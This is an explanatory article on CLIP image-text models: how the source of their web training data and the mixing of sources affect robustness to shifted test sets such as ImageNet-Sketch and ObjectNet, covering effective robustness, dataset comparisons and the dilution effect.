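# How the source and mixing of pretraining data affect the robustness of image-text models

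## Image-text models, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

An image-text model is a neural network trained on pictures paired with text, usually captions or descriptions from the same web pages. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. The name now refers to both the training method and OpenAI's own models. CLIP models lose much less accuracy than earlier image classifiers when the test images differ from ordinary benchmark photographs, for instance when they are sketches or show objects from odd angles. Researchers call such a difference between two sets of images a distribution shift, and they call a model robust if its accuracy drops little under the shift. A CLIP model's robustness depends heavily on where its training pairs came from, and since 2022 researchers have compared, mixed and filtered web sources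 to find out how.

### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the two vectors of a matching pair together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, take a batch of N pairs and compute the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N-by-N grid with the true pairs on the diagonal. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i to caption j, the loss for image i is

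−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

This loss is small only when the image's own caption scores higher than all the others in the batch. The same loss is also computed for each caption against the N images, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss penalises wrong matches that score close to the right one, and the model learns it during training. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

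The only supervision is which caption came with which image, and *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the same method. Because no one has to label the images, any part of the web that pairs images with text can serve as training data. OpenAI collected 400 million pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. It did not release the dataset, and *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) points out that the datasets for several comparable models are also private. Outside researchers who want to study the effect of the data therefore have to train their own CLIP models, usually much smaller ones, on public datasets.

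A trained CLIP model can classify pictures given only the names of the classes. The user puts each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Accuracy measured this way is called zero-shot accuracy, because the model was not trained on the test in question. The wording of the text affects accuracy. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark, contains both construction cranes and the birds, so the class name alone is ambiguous. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from the template alone and another 3.5 from averaging 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

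### ImageNet and its four variants

The version of ImageNet used in most research sorts photographs into 1,000 classes of animals, objects and scenes. Many of the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). Researchers usually take a model's accuracy on the ImageNet test set as the reference accuracy and compare it with the model's accuracy on shifted images. Four other test sets contain such images.

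ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced it as a new set of photographs, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. People classify the old and new images about equally well, but most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

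Two of the variants contain the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's annotators had to leave out. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch from Google image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted to black and white. It has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) collected ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) mainly from Flickr. It has 30,000 images covering 200 of the classes, including paintings, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures and toys.

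ObjectNet uses photographs and varies how objects appear in them. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes how paid crowd workers used a phone app to photograph objects in their homes with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. It has its own bias, since it includes only common indoor objects that are neither very large nor fragile. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) still reports a drop of about 40–45% from ImageNet accuracy.

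When a variant covers only some of the classes, researchers compute the reference accuracy on the same classes so the two accuracies are comparable.

All four are natural distribution shifts, meaning their images are real and were not altered to fool a classifier. In synthetic shifts, a program adds blur, noise or an adversarial pattern to existing test images. Robustness to one kind is a poor predictor of robustness to the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to image corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-V2, and a correlation of about zero for adversarial attacks.

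A fifth set, ImageNet-A, often appears in the literature but fits the usual analysis badly. It contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 therefore score near chance on it, and stronger ones gain at least eight points on it for every point they gain on ImageNet.

### The accuracy line

Classifiers that do better on ImageNet also do better on its variants, regularly enough that one score can be predicted from the other. Models ranked almost the same on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) plotted the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 219 ImageNet models against their accuracy on the original test. A straight line fitted the transformed values with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit).

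Papers transform accuracies because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so a straight line through the raw values can hold over only part of the range. The logit, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), stretches both ends of the range to infinity. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% adds about 0.36 on the logit scale, while one from 90% to 99% adds about 2.4, which fits the intuition that removing nine in ten errors is the larger improvement. The probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has nearly the same effect, and papers use one or the other.

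Choosing between raw and probit-transformed accuracies makes little difference over the range that most ImageNet models occupy. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports an R² of 0.988 for a straight line through the raw accuracies, and finds that a raw-accuracy line with a single bend fits almost exactly as well as the probit line. The probit line is best taken as a good summary of the data rather than a law.

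The line is useful because it is hard to move a model off it. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, optimiser settings and training time, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of CIFAR-10, a small-image benchmark. Accuracy went up and down, but the models stayed on the same line. More data of the same kind therefore moves a model further up the line.

This pattern does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, and models with the same 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on that two-way task, to 95%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the trend stays curved even after the probit transform when a dataset contains spurious correlations, which are features that happen to occur with a label but are not part of it. The linear trend therefore has to be checked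 for each pair of test sets.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted it to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers and then asked how far above or below it any other model fell. That vertical distance is the model's effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expit(w · logit(reference accuracy) + b)

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and expit is the inverse of the logit, which converts the prediction back to an accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) write the formula in this form in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, but they object to using ImageNet as the only reference for models trained on other data.

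Suppose the line has w = 0.9 and b = −0.5, and a model scores 70% on the reference test. The logit of 0.70 is 0.847, and multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.263. The expit of 0.263 is 0.565, so the line predicts 56.5% on the shifted test. If the model actually scores 62%, its effective robustness is +5.5 percentage points. The table adds three more invented models, measured against the same line.

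| Invented model | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 62.0% | 56.5% | +5.5 |
| D | 50% | 40.0% | 37.8% | +2.2 |

Model B lies further along the same line as A, so its gain of about 11 points in shifted accuracy is what we would expect from a better classifier. C lies above that line because its shifted accuracy is higher than A's while its reference accuracy is the same. For labeling sketches now, B is the best choice, since it gets more of them right than any other model in the table. Someone choosing training data may prefer the data that produced C, because a larger model or a longer training run would normally move it further up a line that is already higher. This assumes that the higher line keeps its shape as models improve.

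Model D has positive effective robustness even though it performs worst of the four on both tests, so effective robustness can mislead when used alone. Taori and colleagues therefore paired it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test, and argued that a useful intervention should improve both.

The same reasoning applies to whole datasets. Several models trained on one data source, with different numbers of examples or lengths of training, form an accuracy line for that source. The gap between two sources' lines at the same reference accuracy is the difference in effective robustness due to the data.

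### What moves a model off the line

Before CLIP, very little gave image models effective robustness to natural distribution shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to increase robustness, and found that most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts available. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its effect was uneven. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and one trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, gained 1.1. Another model trained on JFT-300M had an effective robustness of −0.23.

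Quantity alone could not explain this pattern. When Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet training images by factors of up to 32, or cut the number of classes, the models lost accuracy but stayed on the line. They cautioned that they had only shrunk ImageNet, and that growing it well beyond its original size might have a different effect.

CLIP then produced much larger gains in robustness. Radford and colleagues reported that their zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift. They could not say why, because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. The large and varied dataset was as plausible a cause as the use of language.

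Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (what kinds of images it contains and in what proportions), language during training, language in the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They dismissed size because of the earlier subsampling results. To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both class labels and natural captions. No such dataset existed, so they built ImageNet-Captions by tracing ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same images and the same image encoder design. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against standard accuracy, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither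 came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's already trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not move the models off that line.

This comparison is clean, but the models' accuracy is low. The best caption-trained model in the comparison of caption formats scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. A modest benefit from language would be hard to detect at scores this low.

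In their other main experiment, Fang and colleagues reversed the test by training without a language model on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does show effective robustness. They first trained an image encoder on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that learns to match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, so captions still supplied the labels through simple word matching. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

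The remaining candidates did not explain the robustness either. Of more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names, some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect (as with model D in the table). Other contrastive methods, applied to ImageNet images, gave little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps indirectly, by making varied data easier to assemble. The YFCC result is the strongest evidence for this. YFCC and much of ImageNet both come from Flickr, so the website of origin cannot by itself explain why models trained on them fall on different lines. How people chose the images must matter too.

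Later work on matched data supports the same conclusion about language. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, built captioned and labelled training sets for 100 ImageNet classes and found that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million pairs. They mainly measured average accuracy on the shifted sets, so the result concerns raw accuracy more than how far that accuracy was above a trend line. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, disagree, arguing that the language part probably contributes because image-text models took 14 of the top 15 places for raw shifted accuracy among 326 public models. That comparison does not hold the training data fixed.

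The more pressing limitation was that Fang and colleagues had trained on only two datasets, YFCC-15M and ImageNet-Captions, the second of which has fewer than half a million images. This was enough to show that the training distribution matters, but not to show which distributions help with which shifts. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues widened the comparison to six web sources.

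## Six web sources, one CLIP model trained on each

Nguyen and colleagues took six public datasets of captioned images, trained the same kind of CLIP model on each, and compared the models' accuracy lines on the four ImageNet variants. No dataset was the most robust on every variant. In later experiments, which source looked best also depended on how long the model trained and which part of the source it trained on.

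### Where the pairs came from

| Dataset | Taken from | Pairs | What the collectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | Flickr | 14.8 million | Photos with a natural-language title or an English description |
| LAION | Common Crawl | 15.5 million | A random sample of pairs that passed a CLIP filter |
| CC-12M (Conceptual Captions) | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | Images with alt-text |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 million | Posts from 350 hand-picked forums, 2008–2020 |
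| Shutterstock | The stock-image site of that name | 15.5 million | A crawl of the site in 2021 |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | Images with English reference descriptions |

Common Crawl is an organisation that archives web pages. Alt-text is the description a page's author attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. WIT here refers to a public dataset unrelated to OpenAI's private training set, which has the same abbreviation.

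Two of the six sources had already been heavily filtered. The Flickr photos come from about 99 million that users uploaded under Creative Commons licences between 2004 and 2014 (*YFCC100M*, 2015). According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), much of the accompanying text consists of file names or camera settings, so OpenAI wrote rules to select the 15 million pairs with usable language. LAION's makers instead used an existing CLIP model to measure the similarity between each image and its caption, called the CLIP score, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. Each filter shrank its dataset by a factor of seven or eight. A "source" in these experiments therefore means both a website and the method used to select data from it.

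The sources differ in both their captions and their images. Flickr users write for friends and strangers. For example, one portrait's caption describes it as the fifth in a series of a hundred strangers, and the caption on a picture of ice gives the date and temperature. Wikipedia captions identify particular things, such as "Eight pence note (1778), engraved and printed by Paul Revere". Many CC-12M captions are product listings for phone cases, hoodies and toy machines. Shutterstock's contributors describe their pictures so that customers can find them, and many of the pictures are not photographs ("Payment Failure Icon In Trendy Style Isolated Background"). For RedCaps, the collectors chose forums where people post mostly photographs, usually of subjects other than people.

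### How easily a classifier can tell web datasets apart

The images themselves differ enough between datasets that a neural network can usually tell which dataset a single image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images each from YFCC, CC-12M and DataComp, a filtered dataset from Common Crawl. The network identified the correct dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty researchers with a machine-learning background, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Memorisation cannot explain the network's score, because accuracy on new images stayed at chance when Liu and He repeated the test with three random subsets of YFCC.

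They then ran all 20 three-way combinations of six datasets, adding LAION, WIT and ImageNet to the first three. Accuracy passed 80% in 16 of them and was between 62.8% and 72.1% in the other four. Those four are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, which are both drawn from Common Crawl. Two datasets with the same origin and similar filters are much harder to tell apart than a Flickr dataset and a Wikipedia one.

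Dataset classifiers may get some of their high accuracy from image size rather than content. The datasets differ in the size of their original images, and resizing a picture to fit a network leaves faint traces of its former size. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) fed three trained dataset classifiers a thousand meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The classifiers assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every real image to 112 pixels before enlarging it again cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

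To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou took image features from DINOv2, a model whose training makes it less sensitive to cropping and scale. They used these features to group the images into three clusters, without using the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time, so Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than Liu and He's result suggests.

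The resolution effect is convincing, but the clustering probably understates the differences in content. Three clusters capture only the broadest divisions among web images, so two datasets could contain very different shares of sketches without sketches forming a cluster. Allowing up to ten clusters did not improve the match, though ten is still a coarse division of web images. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 66.9% accuracy, twice the chance level.

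*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) finds that YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people, while CC-12M and DataComp contain more digital graphics such as advertisements and infographics. The datasets also have a shared imbalance. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues) counts how often each ImageNet class appears in several of them, including YFCC-15M, CC-12M and LAION, and finds that common classes outnumber rare ones to the same extreme degree.

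None of this shows which differences between the datasets affect CLIP. A classifier can separate two datasets by traces of resizing that have no effect on how well a model recognises a sketch. Liu and He provided more relevant evidence by training image-only models on one dataset and measuring their loss on the others. Every model had its lowest loss on its own dataset, and the YFCC model's loss rose most on the two Common Crawl datasets. Robustness to the ImageNet variants still has to be measured directly.

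### Results on the four ImageNet variants

Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder and trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. They used eight GPUs with 128 pairs on each, for a total batch of 1,024, far smaller than OpenAI's 32,768. They also varied the number of pairs and epochs and fitted an accuracy line for each source, which makes it possible to compare the 5 million Wikipedia pairs with the 15 million from Flickr.

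On ImageNet-V2, the models trained on all six sources fell on the same line. This is expected because the test set copies ImageNet's collection procedure, so it contains no kind of picture that is common in one source and missing from another. Someone who tested robustness only on ImageNet-V2 would conclude that the source makes no difference.

The sources did differ on the other three variants, and their ranking changed from one variant to another. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, cartoons and toys, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were all well ahead of the other three. RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, even though it was among the weaker sources on ImageNet-R.

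These results fit what the datasets contain. Shutterstock has many drawings, and Reddit users post photographs of ordinary things. The fit is only suggestive, because the sources differ in captions, filters and subject matter all at once, and a controlled test of the drawings came later. The experiment does show that careful curation is not enough to make a model robust. Wikipedia's editors choose and describe their images with care, but models trained on them were no more robust than those trained on lightly filtered data.

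### Data efficiency and larger training sets

An accuracy line doesn't show how much data a model needs to reach a given point on it. A source with a lower line could still be the better choice for a small project if its models gain accuracy with less data. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of each source, ranging from 1 million to 15 million pairs, three times per size, and plotted the logarithm of the error.

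The error fell at widely different rates across sources, and the differences changed with the test set. LAION and CC-12M had similar effective robustness on every variant but behaved differently when the training set was small. Nguyen and colleagues describe these curves as initial experiments because they did little tuning of the training settings, and settings that work well for 15 million pairs may work poorly for 1 million.

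Whether the lines would stay in place with far more data is a harder matter. OpenAI's 400 million pairs are about 26 times as many as the largest dataset here holds, and the company's largest ResNet model took 18 days to train on 592 GPUs. Repeating that for six sources was out of reach, so Nguyen and colleagues gave three reasons to expect the same result at full size:

- OpenAI's own CLIP models, which vary greatly in compute, fall on straight lines under natural distribution shift.
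- The developers of OpenCLIP, the public training code used here, report that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's.
- Miller and colleagues found that models trained on 1% of a dataset stay on the line of the full dataset, and 5 million is roughly 1% of 400 million.

The third reason is the most direct, although those subsets came from CIFAR-10, which has class labels instead of captions. The second is harder to use. If different sources produce different lines, small models trained on them cannot all fall on OpenAI's line, so the observation can hold only for some sources or for shifts where the sources produce the same line. The lines also come only from models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet, and weaker models may behave differently.

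### The same sources under a fixed training budget

A year later, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues trained models on all six sources again as part of *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing training datasets. They used a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) as the image encoder instead of the ResNet-50, and they fixed the number of samples seen, which counts a pair again every time training repeats it. At the benchmark's medium scale, this number is 128 million, or eight to nine passes through a dataset of 15 million pairs. The last row of the table gives a random sample of DataComp's own unfiltered web pool for comparison.

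| Training data (medium scale) | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 15 million | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| CC-12M | 24.5% | 18.9% |
| RedCaps | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| YFCC-15M | 23.2% | 13.7% |
| Shutterstock, 15 million | 22.9% | 19.1% |
| WIT, all languages | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| Random web pairs, 12.8 million | 10.7% | 9.5% |

The YFCC and Shutterstock models differ by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy, so even without a fitted line, it is clear that hardly any of their 5.4-point gap on the shifted sets can come from one model being the better classifier. The gap also appears with a different encoder, which supports the claim that it comes from the data.

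Comparing a model's ImageNet accuracy with its shifted average, across a row, is less reliable. The shifted average covers six sets, the four variants plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, and several of these have 200 classes or fewer. Choosing among fewer classes is easier, so a weak model can score higher on the shifted sets than on ImageNet without being robust. The useful comparisons are between rows with similar ImageNet accuracy. LAION, for instance, leads in both columns, but any model with 27% accuracy on ImageNet would have part of its lead on the shifted sets.

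Training on Wikipedia produces a worse model than training on a random sample of the web, and training on only its English pairs is worse still, with 5.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Gadre and colleagues took their captions from a different text field than Nguyen and colleagues had, so the poor result is not specific to one choice of caption. One plausible reason is that Wikipedia captions name a particular person, mountain or banknote, whereas ImageNet labels are general categories.

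The ranking of the sources also depends on the training budget. At the small scale, where models see a tenth as many samples as at the medium scale, CC-12M led LAION on ImageNet by 9.9% to 8.3%. At the medium scale, LAION led by 27.0% to 24.5%. A short test run could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong dataset for a longer run, even when the two sources' accuracy lines nearly coincide.

### How much one source varies inside

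Shutterstock labels its images as photographs, illustrations or vector drawings (graphics built from geometric shapes). Gadre and colleagues used a larger crawl of 106 million pairs, 58 million of them photographs, and trained on each kind separately. The large scale processes ten times as many samples during training as the medium scale and uses an encoder that needs more compute, ViT-B/16.

| Part of Shutterstock | ImageNet, medium | Shifted sets, medium | ImageNet, large | Shifted sets, large |
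|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 34.2% | 20.9% | 48.5% | 30.4% |
| Illustrations | 5.3% | 9.4% | 33.7% | 20.3% |
| Vector drawings | 7.2% | 15.1% | 12.6% | 22.3% |
| All three | 31.3% | 25.4% | 50.0% | 41.2% |

At the large scale, the model trained on photographs alone and the one trained on everything are 1.5 points apart on ImageNet and 10.8 points apart on the shifted sets. The 10.8-point gap is twice the gap between YFCC and Shutterstock at the medium scale. The full collection is also bigger, but size should move a model along its line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Much of Shutterstock's apparent robustness seems to come from its drawings, and a dataset builder who kept only the photographs would lose that benefit.

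The model trained only on vector drawings recognises photographs poorly, scoring 12.6% on ImageNet even at the large scale. Yet it scores 22.3% on the shifted sets, more than the medium-scale photograph model, which has an ImageNet accuracy of 34.2%. At the medium scale, the illustration model resembles the vector model, scoring higher on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, but at the large scale it resembles the photograph model. This abrupt change may be due to an error in the published figures, but it does not affect the comparison between photographs and the full collection.

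The website a dataset comes from is a rough guide to how robust a model trained on it will be. Two models trained on Shutterstock data can have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but score 30% and 41% on the shifted sets.

### Whether quality is one quantity

The CLIP score is a popular measure of data quality. To test it, Gadre and colleagues trained a model on 5 million random image-text pairs from each of four sources, then compared each model's accuracy with the average CLIP score of its source.

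| Source | Average CLIP score | ImageNet | Average of ImageNet and its variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 0.314 | 21.0% | 28.3% |
| CC-12M | 0.306 | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| RedCaps | 0.281 | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| YFCC | 0.262 | 22.6% | 24.6% |

Shutterstock has the highest average CLIP score of the four sources but the lowest ImageNet accuracy. When accuracy on the variants is included, Shutterstock rises to third and YFCC, which has the lowest CLIP score, drops to last. A second, larger CLIP model gave the same ranking by score. Four sources are too few for a reliable correlation, but they show that choosing the source with the highest average score can be a mistake.

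The reason is fairly clear, since the score measures how well a caption matches its picture. Shutterstock's captions match very well because contributors write them so that people can find the images by searching. But an accurately captioned icon of a failed payment does little to help a model distinguish the many dog breeds in ImageNet. The score also comes from one particular model, so it will favour whatever that model already handles well. It can still be useful for choosing pairs within a single source, where filtering by it removes captions unrelated to their images.

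The ranking of the sources also changes with the task, so no single ranking by quality fits all the results. In the medium-scale runs, RedCaps was close to YFCC and CC-12M on ImageNet, but on retrieval, where the model matches captions with the right images, it scored 17.8%, compared with 24.5% for YFCC and 28.9% for CC-12M.

Some datasets are better than others on every test. The 15 million LAION pairs beat the random web sample on ImageNet, the shifted sets and retrieval, and all five other sources beat Wikipedia. Dataset quality is real in this looser sense, but it does not rank all the datasets.

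Results are also mixed for much larger datasets, though these are filtered web crawls rather than data from individual websites. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) trained models on three datasets of 1.4 billion image-text pairs each and fitted curves of error against training compute. On ImageNet, error fell faster with DataComp than with Re-LAION, a cleaned-up successor to LAION. On retrieval the two were about equal, with Re-LAION slightly ahead. The third dataset, DFN, led on both tasks, but it was tested over a smaller range of compute. Its makers filtered it with a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and on MS-COCO, the dataset behind the retrieval test, so its lead may partly reflect a close match to these two tests.

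## Mixing Flickr and Common Crawl data: the dilution effect

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing pretraining sources "dilutes" the robustness of the best one. No single source had given the most robust model on every ImageNet variant, so they tested whether training on several sources would combine their strengths. They drew pairs at random from two or more sources and trained a single CLIP model on the result, which they call input mixing. Wherever the sources differed, the mixed model was less robust than a model trained only on the best source for that shift.

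### Flickr and Common Crawl in varying proportions

The main experiments combine YFCC, from Flickr, with LAION, from Common Crawl. Nguyen and colleagues took 7.5 million pairs from each source, keeping the total at 15 million so that dataset size would not affect the comparison. They then compared the mixture's accuracy line with the lines for models trained on 15 million YFCC pairs and 15 million LAION pairs. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the mixture's line fell between the other two. ImageNet-V2 can't show dilution because all the sources share one line there.

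To test whether the dilution arose because the mixture contained only half of each source, Nguyen and colleagues also trained on all 30 million pairs together. The resulting line was nearly the same as the 15-million mixture's. The 30-million set includes every pair that the LAION-only models trained on, plus about as many Flickr pairs. On ImageNet-R, where LAION is the stronger source, adding Flickr pairs therefore lowered the line without any LAION data being removed. Both mixtures were half Flickr and half Common Crawl, so their similar lines fit the earlier finding that the kind of data determines the line and the amount determines where a model falls on it.

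They also lowered YFCC's share in steps from 100% to zero, keeping the total at 15 million, and the line moved smoothly from YFCC's position to LAION's. No ratio produced a line above both, as at least one should have if the two sources complemented each other. The results are plotted without figures for the gaps between lines, so they do not establish that a half-and-half mixture lands exactly halfway.

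### Reddit, all six sources, and images without text

Mixing YFCC with RedCaps, the Reddit dataset, produced the same pattern. At every ratio tried, the mixture's line lay between those of the two sources. Neither dataset went through a CLIP filter, so the effect is not specific to LAION or its filter.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined all six sources, taking 2.7 million pairs from each for a total of about 16 million. On each shift, this mixture was less robust than the best single source for that shift. But equal shares are a crude way to mix sources, since a sixth of the pairs came from Wikipedia, the weakest source in the *DataComp* comparison. The experiment is good evidence against adding sources only for variety, but it doesn't rule out that a better-chosen mixture could be more robust.

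To test whether the effect depends on captions, they repeated the experiment with ordinary classifiers. They used CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and combines CIFAR-10's images with shrunken photographs from ImageNet. They trained three sizes of ResNet on 50,000 images from one dataset, the other, or both, varied the number of epochs, and plotted accuracy on one test set against accuracy on the other. The models trained on both datasets again fell on a line between the lines for models trained on only one.

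The result shows that neither text nor CLIP's contrastive loss is necessary for the pattern. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because each test set matches one of the training sets. A model trained on CIFAR-10 will do relatively well on CIFAR-10's own test set, and a model trained on both datasets should fall between the models trained on only one. The CLIP experiments avoid this problem because ImageNet and its variants are separate from all six training sets.

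Shi and colleagues partially replicated this result with more models. They trained 38 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images mixed at various ratios and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a shifted counterpart of CIFAR-10. With a single reference test, average effective robustness was −1.65 points for models trained on CIFAR-10 alone, −0.64 for the mixtures and +3.91 for models trained on ImageNet alone. The mixtures varied by about 1.8 points around their average, so the ordering holds for the group averages but not necessarily for individual models. The gaps shrink when the prediction uses a reference test for each training set, which raises the wider problem of how to compare models trained on different data.

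### What dilution claims

Dilution means that the mixture's accuracy line lies between the lines of its sources, so at equal ImageNet accuracy the mixed model does worse on a shift than a model trained on the best source for that shift. This does not mean that adding data lowers accuracy. The invented numbers below illustrate this, with all three lines having a slope of 1 on the logit scale.

| Training data (invented) | Sketch accuracy at 40% on ImageNet | Sketch accuracy at 50% on ImageNet |
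|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 15% | 21% |
| Half Flickr, half Common Crawl | 20% | 28% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | 36% |

Suppose a team has a model trained on Common Crawl that scores 40% on ImageNet and 27% on sketches. The team adds a large amount of Flickr data, and the new model scores 50% on ImageNet and 28% on sketches. The new model is better on both tests, but it is on a lower line relating sketch accuracy to ImageNet accuracy. If the team had reached 50% on ImageNet by adding more Common Crawl data instead, the model would have scored 36% on sketches.

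Whether dilution matters in practice therefore depends on whether more data is available from the best source. If it is, adding data from a worse source instead makes the model less robust. Once the best source is used up, adding data from the worse one may still improve accuracy, even on the shifted images.

The mixture's line is still above that of the worse source. Someone who cares equally about sketches and household objects, or who doesn't know what kinds of images a model will meet, may reasonably prefer a mixture that is second-best on both to a source that is best on one and poor on the other. In her doctoral dissertation, *Data as Foundation* (2026), Thao Nguyen sums up the result as showing that "indiscriminately mixing different web data sources undermines model generalization". "Indiscriminately" is important because every mixture in these experiments was a random sample. "Undermines"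 is true only in comparison with the best source for a given shift.

### Averaging the outputs of separate models

Another way to combine sources is to train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Nguyen and colleagues call this output mixing, and it is more commonly known as ensembling. For YFCC and LAION it works as follows:

1. Train one CLIP model on YFCC and another on LAION, with the same encoder and settings.
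2. Take the version of each model saved after the same epoch.
3. Show both models a test image. Each model gives every class a score, based on how similar the image's vector is to the vector of the class name.
4. Average the two scores for each class and choose the class with the highest average.
5. Measure the pair's accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted test set, then repeat with versions saved after other epochs.

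These class scores are also called logits, but they are unrelated to the logit transformation of accuracies. In general, the combined score of class c is

score(c) = α · score_YFCC(c) + (1 − α) · score_LAION(c)

where α is the weight given to the YFCC model. Suppose that for a sketch of a heron the YFCC model scores "crane" at 3.0 and "heron" at 2.0, while the LAION model scores them at 1.0 and 2.5. With equal weights, the averages are 2.0 for "crane" and 2.25 for "heron", so the ensemble gets the sketch right although one of its members got it wrong.

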